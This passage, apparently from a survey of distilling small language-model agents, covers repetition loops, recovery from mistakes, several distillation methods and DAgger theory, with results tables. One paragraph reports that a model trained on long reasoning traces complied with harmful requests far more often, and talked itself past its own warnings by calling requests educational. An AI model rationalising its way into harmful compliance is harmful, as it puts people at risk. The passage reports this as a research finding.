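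Cao and colleagues call the problem progress stagnation. They score every turn after the first from 0 to 1, in three ways:

- The lexical score measures shared wording with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common in the same order.
- The semantic score compares the meanings of two turns, using a model that converts each one into a list of numbers. This catches paraphrases.
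- For the judgment score, GPT-5.4 reads the trajectory and rates how far each turn repeats earlier failed strategies.

The lexical score for turn $i$ is

$$S_i=\max_{j<i}\ \text{ROUGE-L}\,(r_i\oplus a_i,\ r_j\oplus a_j)$$

where $\oplus$ joins a turn's thought $r$ to its action $a$. The maximum covers all earlier turns because a loop can be several turns long. Suppose an agent searches for "elevation range eastern sector Colorado orogeny" and then for "elevation eastern sector of Colorado orogeny". The queries have six words each and share five in the same order, so they score 5/6, or about 0.83.

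The cloned students repeated themselves much more than GPT-4.1 did on all three scores. The gap grew at later turns and in smaller students, and the lexical score sometimes came close to 0.9. Correlations between the three scores were above 0.92.

Part of the rise at later turns comes from how the score is calculated. Turn 9 has eight earlier turns to resemble and turn 2 has only one, so the maximum tends to increase even if the agent's behavior doesn't change. Comparing student with teacher accounts for this bias, because the teacher's score has it too. But since only unfinished attempts reach turn 9, a student may get there on ordinary questions and GPT-4.1 only on unusually hard ones, so the two averages can cover different questions.

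The trend with size is easier to trust because it also appears in the agents' retrievals. Cao and colleagues counted how often a HotpotQA search returned the same passages as an earlier one. In the table below, the smaller cloned students of each family repeated more retrievals, and the 1B Gemma student repeated them in 45 percent of its searches.

The students stagnated about as badly on their training questions, for which they had seen a successful trajectory, as on unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliarity can't be the main cause. Stagnation persisted when Cao and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a small added set, and it was sometimes worse in the Qwen students.

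Two transcripts suggest different reasons why distilled agents get stuck. In one, a Qwen3-1.7B student puts the keywords from both halves of a two-part question into a single search, gets no useful results, and keeps rewording that search. It apparently never splits the question up, which is a reasoning gap. In the other, a Qwen3-4B student identifies that its first search failed but then runs nearly the same one again.

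### Attempts to reduce repetition

Cao and colleagues tested a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already written, and found little or no benefit on HotpotQA. The cloned Qwen3-4B student scored 66.6 percent without a penalty, and 66.2, 65.6 and 61.6 percent with increasingly strong ones. The cloned Llama-3.2-3B student went from 61.6 percent to 62.0, 61.2 and 58.0. These results suggest that repeated wording is not the whole problem. One likely reason the penalty didn't help more is that it also discourages names and code the agent has to write again, but doesn't stop the agent from following the same failed plan in other words.

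In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was shown its own solutions of at least four steps and asked for shorter ones, to remove repetition from the demonstrations. This cut the average from 4.98 steps to 2.65. Students trained on the shorter trajectories scored 66.4 and 62.0 percent, almost the same as before, so the length of the teacher's demonstrations doesn't seem to be what limits these students. Shorter demonstrations also contain even fewer examples of something going wrong.

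Their own method, Progress-Aware Distillation, uses the student's attempts as examples of what to avoid. The cloned student makes one attempt at each training question, and further training makes the teacher's trajectory more probable relative to the student's. For one question, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(\tau)-\ell_\theta(\tilde\tau)]-f\big)-\lambda\log p_\theta(\tau\mid x)$$

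Here $\tau$ is the teacher's trajectory and $\tilde\tau$ is the student's. $\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token, excluding observations, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2.5 and $\lambda$ to 1. The last term is the ordinary cloning loss. Without it, training could widen the gap between the trajectories while making both less probable.

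The margin $f$ controls how hard training pushes the two apart:

$$f=c_0\big(\alpha\max\{0,\Delta S\}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{wrong answer}]\big)$$

$\Delta S$ is the student's average stagnation score minus the teacher's, and the last factor is 1 if the student's answer differs from the teacher's and 0 otherwise. With $c_0$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.5, a student that stagnates 0.3 more than the teacher has a margin of 0.325 if its answer is wrong and 0.075 if it is right. When the two trajectories are equally probable per token, the update's weight is 0.58 for the wrong answer and 0.52 for the right one. The weight would still be 0.50 with no margin, so the method pushes down the probability of all the student's attempts to some extent, including good ones.

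This table gives each student's average accuracy on MATH and HotpotQA, and the share of HotpotQA retrievals that repeated earlier ones, all in percent. GPT-4.1 averaged 80.7 percent.

| Student | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, cloned | Accuracy, new method | Repeated retrievals, cloned | Repeated retrievals, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3 | 74.2 | 78.0 | 14.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.8 | 62.2 | 67.9 | 19.4 | 6.5 |
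| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6 | 49.0 | 52.7 | 28.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 61.8 | 67.2 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8 | 58.6 | 62.8 | 16.5 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.3 | 35.9 | 41.6 | 28.3 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.6 | 56.4 | 61.0 | 18.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3.8 | 28.6 | 33.2 | 45.1 | 6.7 |

Cloning raised accuracy by 24 points on average, and the new method added nearly five more. The students also used about a fifth fewer tokens. Their stagnation scores fell, but that is weak evidence by itself because the training used the lexical score. Repeated retrievals also fell, which is more convincing because the loss didn't include them. All eight students also found new relevant evidence in a larger share of their searches.

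Much of the gain in accuracy remains without measuring stagnation. When Cao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0, so that the margin depended only on whether the answer was wrong, Qwen3-4B still averaged 76.4 percent, which kept 2.2 of the 3.8 points gained with the full method. Llama-3.1-8B kept 4.4 of 5.4 points, and Gemma-3-4B kept 3.2 of 4.6. Contrasting the student's attempts with the teacher's seems to account for most of the gain, with the stagnation score adding 1.0 to 1.6 points.

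The results also don't separate preventing stagnation from recovering from it, since both would lower the stagnation score. On the two-part question, the student trained with the new method searched for one half and then the other, so it never had to escape from a bad search. In another example, the student recovered by changing its approach after failing twice.

### Why small models repeat themselves

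Some of this repetition exists before any agent training. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six ordinary instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model read a history containing a failed tool call or program and its error message. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 6 to 54 percent after the failure entered the history. When the models always chose their most probable token, they copied the failed action exactly in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure was added.

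To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. 83 percent of the effect remained, so most of the harm comes from having the text of the call in the context, where the model tends to copy it. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76 percent of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition, because a model that always picks its most probable action will do the same thing again in the same context. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, so the models were reading errors they hadn't made.

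Copying explains why a loop continues, but not why an agent fails to find a better move. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on maths problems that a model answers in one long stretch of reasoning. They counted an answer as looping if the same stretch of roughly 30 words appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers, and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4 percent. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher.

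Their explanation starts from a decision at which the teacher takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and goes back over something it has already written 30 percent of the time. The correct step depends on the problem. Suppose the student cannot tell which of five possible steps is correct. The cloning loss is then lowest when the student gives each of them 14 percent and keeps going back at 30 percent. In general, if the teacher goes back with probability $p$ and the student cannot distinguish $n$ ways forward, each of those gets

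$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

while going back still gets $p$. A student that always chooses its most probable option will go back, face the same decision, and go back again. It has copied exactly how often the teacher goes back. But the teacher knows how to continue afterwards and the student doesn't, so a harmless habit in the teacher traps the student.

Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on walks through a graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. At each step, the training walks had a 30 percent chance of returning to the start. The trained model kept bouncing between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in 5.5 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for picking a branch at random. When the branches were short enough for it to learn the right choice, it hardly looped.

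Adding randomness to the model's choices breaks these loops but doesn't teach it the right branch. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model's random walks averaged 67 steps, whereas a perfect learner's would average 25.

The model can also loop when no choice is hard to learn. If several branches are equally good, small errors in training make it slightly more likely to choose one, and it tends to favour the same one each time it returns. Training on walks that slightly favoured untried branches removed these loops. This suggests that demonstrations for agents might be better if the teacher tried something different whenever it returned to the same decision.

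Real reasoning models are much harder to analyse, but one case fits the explanation. Pipis and colleagues cut off an answer by OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop and had the teacher continue it. The teacher made substantial progress without looping, so progress was still possible from that point.

An agent whose search has failed may face a similar choice between rewording the query, which it can always do, and finding the right new approach, which depends on the question. Cao and colleagues had their agents always choose the most probable token. Pipis and colleagues found the most looping in this setting, so Cao's agents may have repeated themselves more than they would in ordinary use.

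### Learning to act on a warning

The software around an agent, called a harness, manages the model's context, tools and feedback, and it can detect many loops without help from the model. In *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied whether small student models learn to act on what a harness reports. Their main test was ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet.

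At each step, their harness lists where the agent is, what it holds, which places it has visited, and how many steps remain. It also warns the agent when an action has failed at least twice in the same state, and when the agent has reached no new state for five steps. Training works like this:

1. The student attempts a task with the harness on.
2. At each situation the student reaches, the teacher writes a thought and an action, and the student learns to imitate both.
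3. The teacher then answers again with the harness's text removed from the history.
4. If the teacher's two actions differ, the student learns to prefer the one chosen with the harness's information.
5. The developer drops this preference if the chosen action contradicts the harness's records, for example by using an object the agent isn't holding.

Suppose the task is to buy a blue shirt in size M, and the student has opened the right product page. The harness notes that the student hasn't selected a size. With that note, the teacher selects M. Without it, the teacher clicks "buy". Comparing the two actions shows the student exactly where the note should change its decision. The preference loss is

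$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t=\frac{\log p_\theta(a^+\mid s_t,r_t)}{|a^+|}-\frac{\log p_\theta(a^-\mid s_t,r_t)}{|a^-|}$$

where $a^+$ is the teacher's action with the harness information, $a^-$ is its action without it, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an action. The situation $s_t$ includes the harness's text, and $r_t$ is a thought the student wrote itself.

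Using the student's own thought matters because the student must act on its own reasoning after training. It also keeps the teacher's style out of the comparison. When Choi and colleagues compared the teacher's full responses instead, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks fell from 63.4 to 59.7 percent. The student still imitates the teacher's thoughts at step 2, so the method doesn't avoid the teacher's style altogether.

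The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-8B. Choi and colleagues compared their method with four others that train the student in situations it reaches itself. OPD is ordinary on-policy distillation. SAGE-OPD gives more weight to turns that the teacher thinks need correcting. In Guided-OPD, the teacher takes over some turns, but fewer as training goes on. In SOPD, the teacher writes a full step in every situation and the student imitates it. The table gives percentages for ALFWorld, where every agent ran with the harness on.

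| Agent | Attempts with no stall or repeated failed action | Stalls escaped | Avoided an action just reported as failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 64.6 | 47.0 | 79.4 |
| Untrained student | 20.4 | 46.8 | 61.2 |
| OPD | 64.2 | 42.9 | 52.9 |
| SAGE-OPD | 60.2 | 32.4 | 52.3 |
| Guided-OPD | 60.6 | 18.8 | 28.6 |
| SOPD | 62.0 | 50.0 | 67.3 |
| Harness-Aware Distillation | 75.9 | 59.7 | 91.1 |

The four standard methods roughly tripled prevention, but none clearly improved recovery. The untrained student escaped 46.8 percent of its stalls, and three of the four trained students escaped a smaller share. The student trained with Harness-Aware Distillation escaped 59.7 percent. It also solved 63.4 percent of the unfamiliar tasks, compared with 47.0 percent for the best standard method and 51.5 percent for the teacher.

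The lower recovery rates don't prove that training made the students worse at escaping stalls. Each agent's rate covers only the stalls it got into, and a better agent may avoid the easy ones. Suppose the untrained student gets into 60 easy stalls and escapes 70 percent of them, and gets into 40 hard ones and escapes 12 percent. Its overall rate is 46.8 percent. If training prevents 45 of the easy stalls and changes nothing else, the rate falls to about 28 percent, even though the student is just as good at escaping any given stall. The same problem affects the last column, and it makes Harness-Aware Distillation's result more impressive, because that student had the fewest attempts with stalls and still escaped the largest share.

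The teacher escaped only 47.0 percent of its own stalls, almost the same rate as the untrained student. Even a student that imitated this teacher perfectly would therefore have learned little about escaping stalls.

Choi and colleagues describe one task in which every trained student puts a cup in the microwave and then tries to heat it, which fails because the agent must be holding the cup. The students trained with standard methods repeat useless actions until they run out of steps. The student trained with Harness-Aware Distillation also gets stuck, but after the harness reports that five steps have produced nothing new, it picks the cup up again and heats it. The harness's warnings about failed actions quote the action, and Gumaan's results suggest this should encourage a small model to repeat it. The Harness-Aware student avoided the quoted action 91 percent of the time, so training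 can evidently overcome the tendency to copy.

The student still relies on the harness, and its success on unfamiliar tasks fell from 63.4 to 40.3 percent when the harness was turned off. It may be reasonable for a small agent to leave some of its recovery to software. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a separate program to decide which repair to try next and when to undo a repair.

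### Whether imitation destroyed recovery or never taught it

Cao and colleagues report the accuracy of the untrained students but compare stagnation only among the teacher and the trained students. Their results show that cloned students repeat themselves more than GPT-4.1, but not whether the students already did so before training. Gumaan's results make it likely that they did. The smallest students also had little ability to lose, since three of the eight students answered at most about 10 percent of the questions correctly before training.

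Another of Cao and colleagues' experiments suggests that the teacher's style isn't the only cause of repetition. They trained the cloned students further on the students' own attempts that had reached the right answer. Accuracy didn't improve, and the lexical stagnation score rose in all four comparisons, including a rise from 0.638 to 0.766 for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. Filtering only by final answer also keeps repetitive attempts that eventually succeed, and training on these may have reinforced the repetition.

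Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also reduce repetition. In *SciAgentGym*, a model fine-tuned on scientific trajectories made fewer redundant tool calls, and its accuracy with tools rose by about 7 percent.

Choi and colleagues measured an untrained student, and their results fit the view that training doesn't teach recovery. However, they didn't test plain cloning, and all the standard methods they compared already trained the student on situations it had reached itself. Premise 3 implies that such training should help with recovery, but it wasn't enough with a teacher that was no better at escaping stalls. The test by He and colleagues avoids the problem of unequal stalls. Their untrained Qwen3-8B recovered from only 8 percent of its mistakes, so it had little recovery skill for training to destroy.

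The best evidence that training adds a harmful habit comes from single answers. Pipis and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models in the Qwen and Phi-4 families rarely looped, while related models trained to reason at length looped often. This was despite a looser definition of looping for the instruction-tuned models, which should have made their loops easier to find. However, some of the instruction-tuned models are not the versions the reasoning models were trained from, and longer answers give a model more chances to loop. Still, the pattern fits the second reading of "distort", in which the student copies a habit that works for the teacher but not for itself.

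For agents, the third reading has the most support so far, because the untrained students were already poor at recovering and standard training did little to change that. A direct test would be to run He and colleagues' comparison on one student before and after plain cloning. If the student rescued fewer attempts after cloning, imitation would have damaged recovery as well as failing to teach it.

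Agents may not always need separate training to recover from errors. In *SteerDistill* (2026), the teacher's corrections start from the history before an error, so they teach the student to avoid the error rather than repair it. The trained student still repaired some errors by itself. When the environment rejected an attempt to write to a missing file, the student created the file and tried again. When a messaging tool rejected its call, the student fixed the call, found that no user was logged in, logged in, and sent the message. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the student recovers, and in both the error message made the next step fairly clear. An agent gets much less guidance from a search that returns plausible but irrelevant pages.

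## Where plain imitation works

The students that Cao and colleagues trained by cloning repeated themselves more than their teacher, but cloning raised their accuracy by 24 points on average. Other experiments also show large gains from imitation, and these gains are the best evidence against the argument that imitation distorts a small agent's planning and recovery. In some cases, what looks like damage may only mean that the developer stopped training too early.

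### Small agents that match larger models

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to imitate about 2,000 successful trajectories from a 32-billion-parameter teacher in the same family. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same students on step-by-step solutions the teacher wrote without tools. They tested all the students on eight benchmarks, four with questions that require several facts and four with maths problems. Six of the eight were unlike the training data.

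The table gives average scores in percent. The last two columns add a change to the teacher's opening thought and a voting step, both explained below.

| Student | Step-by-step solutions | Step-by-step solutions with retrieved documents | Agent trajectories | With new opening thought | With new opening thought and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 21.2 | 24.6 | 28.0 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
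| 3B | 27.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 33.5 | 32.1 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.6 |

With plain cloning, the 1.5B and 3B agents matched the next larger student trained on step-by-step solutions. The 0.5B agent needed both additions to match the 1.5B student, and it still did worse when that student was given retrieved documents. The cloned 7B agent did about as well as the 32B teacher, which averaged 39.5 percent without tools.

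Much of this advantage probably comes from the tools. An agent that can run code and search several times doesn't have to do long multiplication in text or remember obscure facts. The results are good evidence that a small model can learn to use tools by imitation, but Kang and colleagues didn't test whether it would have learned more from training on its own attempts.

On MATH-500, working as an agent seems to have lowered the 7B student's score, and cloning made up some of the loss. The untrained student scored 71.8 percent when it reasoned step by step but only 56.0 percent as an agent, and cloning raised its agent score to 62.2 percent. The teacher, without any training, also fell from 79.2 to 69.2 percent when it worked as an agent.

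### Changing the teacher's opening thought

Kang and colleagues suspected that the teacher lost accuracy because, as an agent, it no longer laid out the problem first. Their remedy, the first-thought prefix, changes how the teacher begins:

1. The teacher starts an ordinary step-by-step solution, and the developer keeps only the first step.
2. The developer places that step at the start of the teacher's first thought as an agent.
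3. The teacher completes the thought and carries on with its tools.
4. The student learns from the resulting trajectory in the usual way. It gets no prefix when it works alone.

On the harder MATH training problems, this raised the teacher's success rate from 58.4 to 67.1 percent. The student therefore imitates a different opening and also trains on slightly more data. Based on the teacher's success rates, about 2,110 trajectories would pass the filter instead of 1,960.

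The prefix raised every student's average by 0.7 to 2.4 points, but each student did worse on three or four of the eight benchmarks. A few problems on a small test can also shift the average. The 1.5B agent gained 1.1 points overall, largely because it solved seven of 90 AIME problems instead of one. Without AIME, its gain is about 0.2 points.

The prefix also made students search less. An opening that helps a student plan a maths solution can encourage it to guess facts. For example, one question asks about a city connected with the founder of geometry. The 3B agent trained with the prefix wrote that the founder was Euclid without searching, while the one trained without it looked the founder up. The same problem appears in the High Plains example, where the teacher relies on memory and skips a search.

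Voting needs no further training. At each step, the agent drafts eight thoughts with actions, and the software discards any drafts whose code fails. It then chooses an action with the most common result among those left.

### When a fall in scores is temporary

A student's scores can fall early in training and rise later. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on long maths solutions and tested them repeatedly on other subjects. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight passes over about 20,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent except for the last column.

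| Passes over the data | Maths (MATH-500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

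After one pass of training, the model scored six points lower on instruction following than before, but after four passes it scored slightly higher than at the start. A researcher who stopped after one pass might therefore conclude that imitation had damaged the model.

The answer lengths suggest that this happened because the model learned to write long answers before it learned to reason well in them. Its early answers kept exploring unproductive paths, and they became shorter as the scores recovered. If a student's answers are still getting shorter, more training may well help.

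Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of updates of the same size, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, and one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8. A lower learning rate hurt performance in short runs. After one pass, the model scored 54.3 percent on IFEval at the usual rate and 40.5 at a fifth of it. Lin and colleagues found that gentler training preserved general ability, but with long traces it may only prolong the early phase when the model does poorly. Ren and colleagues saw broad overfitting only when they doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and made 16 passes.

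Longer training didn't make up for poor data. Training on human solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, often with missing steps, lowered the coding score from 37.5 to 20.4 percent. Training instead on Qwen3-32B's final solutions, without the long thinking before them, raised it to 40.3 percent. Long traces for Countdown, a number puzzle that involves no programming, raised it to 43.8 percent, presumably because the model learned something general about trying options and checking them.

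A model also has to be strong enough to use what it copies. Qwen3-14B gained almost 14 points on MATH-500 from the Countdown traces, while InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but was weaker at maths, gained less than one.

The recovery largely failed in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest Qwen3 model tested. Its maths score fell from 58.9 to 42.9 percent and ended at 56.2. Its coding score went from 9.1 to 7.0, and its science score from 14.3 to 9.4. It improved from 22.0 to 33.7 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3-4B ended well above its starting score in maths and science, a little above it in coding, and slightly below it in following instructions. The even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3.9 to 38.0 percent in maths, but it started with almost no ability to lose, so this wasn't a recovery.

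At the end of training, the 1.7B model's science answers still averaged 28,200 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so it probably failed to finish many of them. In one maths answer, it repeated dozens of times that it should check the same three numbers. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on the same solutions without the long thinking, it kept its maths score and nearly doubled its science score. This fits the earlier evidence that the smallest students struggle with long traces.

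DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, released in early 2025, are a well-known earlier example of small models trained on a large model's long reasoning. Ren and colleagues note a similar pattern in these models, with the 1.5B model often writing longer answers than the 7B and 14B ones.

One kind of damage persisted even in the 14B model. It fully complied with 20.0 percent of harmful requests before training, 23.3 percent after training on the solutions alone, and 53.7 percent after training on the long traces. The model trained on the long traces often began with a warning, then generated reasons to answer, for example that the request was educational.

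These experiments used single answers and models that had only been pretrained. An instruction-tuned agent has more learned behavior to lose, and we can't assume that longer training would restore it. Stopping training early also doesn't obviously explain why Qwen3-0.6B got worse in Kim, Seo and Lee's experiment, since they trained it for 15 passes over DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

### Cloned terminal agents in 2026

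More direct evidence comes from command-line agents. In *FACET*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated about 6,000 terminal tasks with automatic checks and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt them. It completed only 21 percent, although more than half of its failures missed just one or two checks. The researchers trained three student models to imitate 1,200 of the successful trajectories, then tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 realistic tasks.

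| Student | Before cloning | After cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40.8 | 47.6 |

Each gain amounts to six or seven more tasks. The students remained far behind the teacher, which scored 73.0 percent, but all three were competent agents before training and all three improved.

In one rough comparison, imitation seems to have taught Qwen3.5-9B about as much as reinforcement learning did. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the model on the FACET tasks by rewarding its own successful attempts, without a teacher. Its score on the same benchmark rose from 20.5 to 28.8 percent, a gain of 8.3 points, compared with 8.2 from cloning. The starting scores differ because the two teams used different harnesses, so the similarity in gains may be partly luck.

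Ivison and colleagues got much worse results when they tried imitation themselves. Training on a mixture of 327,000 trajectories from several sources lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set, from 41.9 to 31.3 percent and left its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 about the same. The same mixture raised the older Qwen3-8B from 7.3 to 16.4 percent on Terminal-Bench Lite. The older model could barely work in a terminal before training, so there was little existing ability for the training to damage.

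Ivison and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the weak teachers that generated some of the older data. But Qwen3.5-9B also failed to improve when trained on 16,500 trajectories from Qwen3.6-27B, a much better agent. Ivison and colleagues kept the failed trajectories, about half of the set, whereas Shi and colleagues used only successful ones from a still stronger teacher. Either difference could explain why the same student improved only in Shi and colleagues' study.

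Other comparisons confirm how much the data matters. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) compares five trajectory sets by training Qwen3.5-27B the same amount on each. The paper's own set raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5.6 points to 46.8 percent. Three other sets added at most 1.5 points, and a fourth lowered the score by 1.5. The paper's set also added 3.8 points on a benchmark that allows up to 1,000 turns, so imitation can help on long tasks too, although the model still completed only 21.9 percent of them.

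### A better score with poor recovery

None of these gains shows that the students got better at recovering from mistakes. An agent succeeds if it makes no serious mistake, or if it makes one and recovers:

$$P(\text{success}) = q + (1-q)\,r$$

Here $q$ is the share of attempts with no serious mistake, and $r$ is the share of the other attempts that the agent rescues. An untrained agent with $q=0.2$ and $r=0.25$ would complete 40 percent of its tasks. If cloning raises $q$ to 0.5 but lowers $r$ to 0.1, the agent completes 55 percent, even though it has become much worse at recovery. With its old recovery rate, it would have completed 62.5 percent.

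Kang and colleagues' small agents may have remained poor at recovery even though their scores improved. Cloning raised the 0.5B student's HotpotQA score from 2.4 to 34.6 percent, but the researchers observed that smaller agents often kept relying on the first document they retrieved, even when it lacked the answer, instead of searching again. The voting step raises scores further without teaching recovery, because it removes failed code before the agent has to respond to the error.

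### When imitation is enough

Imitation works best on short tasks, where errors have fewer steps over which to compound. Kang and colleagues allowed up to five steps, and the FACET trajectories averaged 12 turns, far fewer than a long software repair takes.

Plain imitation also works well when the student mainly needs to learn the format and the tools. Before training, Kang and colleagues' smaller student models often wrote code that the software couldn't parse or run. Imitation added about 17 points to the 0.5B agent's average but only three to the average of the 7B agent, which could already use the tools fairly well. A student like the 0.5B one also has no useful agent behavior to lose. The FACET results show that a competent agent can still improve, but the choice of data matters more for such an agent.

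The trajectories should be varied and come from a strong teacher, and a small, well-chosen set can work better than a large one. In *SWE-Prime* (2026), coding agents trained on a selected 10 percent of successful trajectories outperformed agents trained on all of them by up to 24 percent in relative terms on SWE-Bench Verified, so filtering for success alone was not enough. For longer tasks, where the student's own mistakes matter more, a developer can mix such demonstrations with corrections of the student's attempts.

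## Letting the teacher step into the student's own attempts

A student's mistakes create situations that rarely appear in a teacher's demonstrations. Several methods therefore let the student act and have the teacher correct or finish the attempt. Most descend from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011 for problems such as steering a car. Coding agents trained this way usually fix more bugs than agents trained only to imitate demonstrations, but it is less clear whether they recover better from mistakes.

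### How DAgger works

DAgger alternates between collecting situations and retraining the student:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the developer trains a first student on its actions.
2. The student attempts the task. At each step, the teacher acts in its place with probability $\beta$, which shrinks from round to round.
3. For every situation the attempt reaches, the teacher supplies the action it would take there, whichever of them actually acted.
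4. The developer adds these situations and answers to all the earlier data and trains a new student on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, the developer keeps the student that performs best in validation.

In the simplest version, the student takes every action after the first round. Letting the teacher take some turns early on can help a weak student reach useful situations.

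Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on the video game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the teacher. A student trained only to copy the planner's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a distance, so its demonstrations never included standing right next to an obstacle, and collecting more of them didn't help. With DAgger, the student ran into obstacles during its own attempts and the planner supplied the right action there, so later students learned to get free.

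In a racing game whose track floats in space, a student trained by behavior cloning kept falling off no matter how many laps it was trained on. A student trained with DAgger never fell off after 15 rounds, each with about one lap of data.

DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. In that task, the student's earlier choices affect only a small part of its input, the previous letter. A language-model agent's input includes everything it has written, so it should benefit more from DAgger.

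### Why the cost grows only linearly

In the worst case, the total error of plain cloning grows with the square of the horizon $H$. A series of hypothetical agents, numbered 0 to $H$, helps explain why DAgger can do better. In agent $k$, the student takes the first $k$ steps and the teacher takes the rest, so agent 0 is the teacher alone and agent $H$ is the student alone.

1. Agents $k-1$ and $k$ behave identically until step $k$, where the teacher acts in one and the student in the other. From then on, the teacher acts in both.
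2. Their costs can therefore differ only if the student departs from the teacher at step $k$. The teacher takes over immediately afterwards, so the departure adds at most $u$, the measure of how recoverable mistakes are.
3. If the student departs at step $k$ with probability $\varepsilon_k$, the expected costs differ by at most $u\varepsilon_k$. Adding the differences over all $H$ steps gives

$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{teacher})+uH\varepsilon$$

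where $J$ is the expected total cost and $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_k$. For an 80-step task with an error rate of 1 percent and $u=3$, the extra cost is at most 2.4, compared with 31.6 for cloning.

That comparison overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates are measured in different situations. The cloning bound uses the student's error rate in situations the teacher reaches. In DAgger's bound, $\varepsilon$ is the student's error rate in situations it reaches by itself, including those that follow its own mistakes, where 1 percent is much harder to achieve.

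The guarantee that DAgger will find such a student depends on further assumptions. Some available student must be able to match the teacher across all the situations collected, and the teacher's share of the turns must approach zero. The training method must also have "no regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single student in hindsight. Ross and colleagues can ensure this for bowl-shaped losses, but a neural network's loss doesn't have that shape. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uH$, but the studies of language-model agents described below use at most five.

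### When agreeing with the teacher is the wrong goal

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad, which can reward the wrong behaviour. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the teacher steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. A student that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with its teacher almost all the time.

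An alternative, AggreVaTe, considers the consequences of each action. The student begins the task and tries an action at a random step, then the teacher finishes. The developer scores the rest of the attempt, and the student learns to prefer actions that lead to better scores when the teacher takes over.

Letting the teacher step in still assumes that a good position for the teacher is also good for the student. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. If the teacher can drive the narrow road, AggreVaTe will direct the student onto it, even if every available student would fall off. A search agent faces a similar problem when its teacher remembers an answer and skips the lookup.

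DAgger also has practical drawbacks for language models. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer notes that a single corrected action doesn't produce a finished patch for unit tests to check. If the teacher is asked at every step, it may also have to reprocess the whole history each time. Lyu and colleagues add that many of an agent's actions prove right or wrong only later, and that DAgger treats the teacher's actions as always correct.

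### How far cloned coding agents drift

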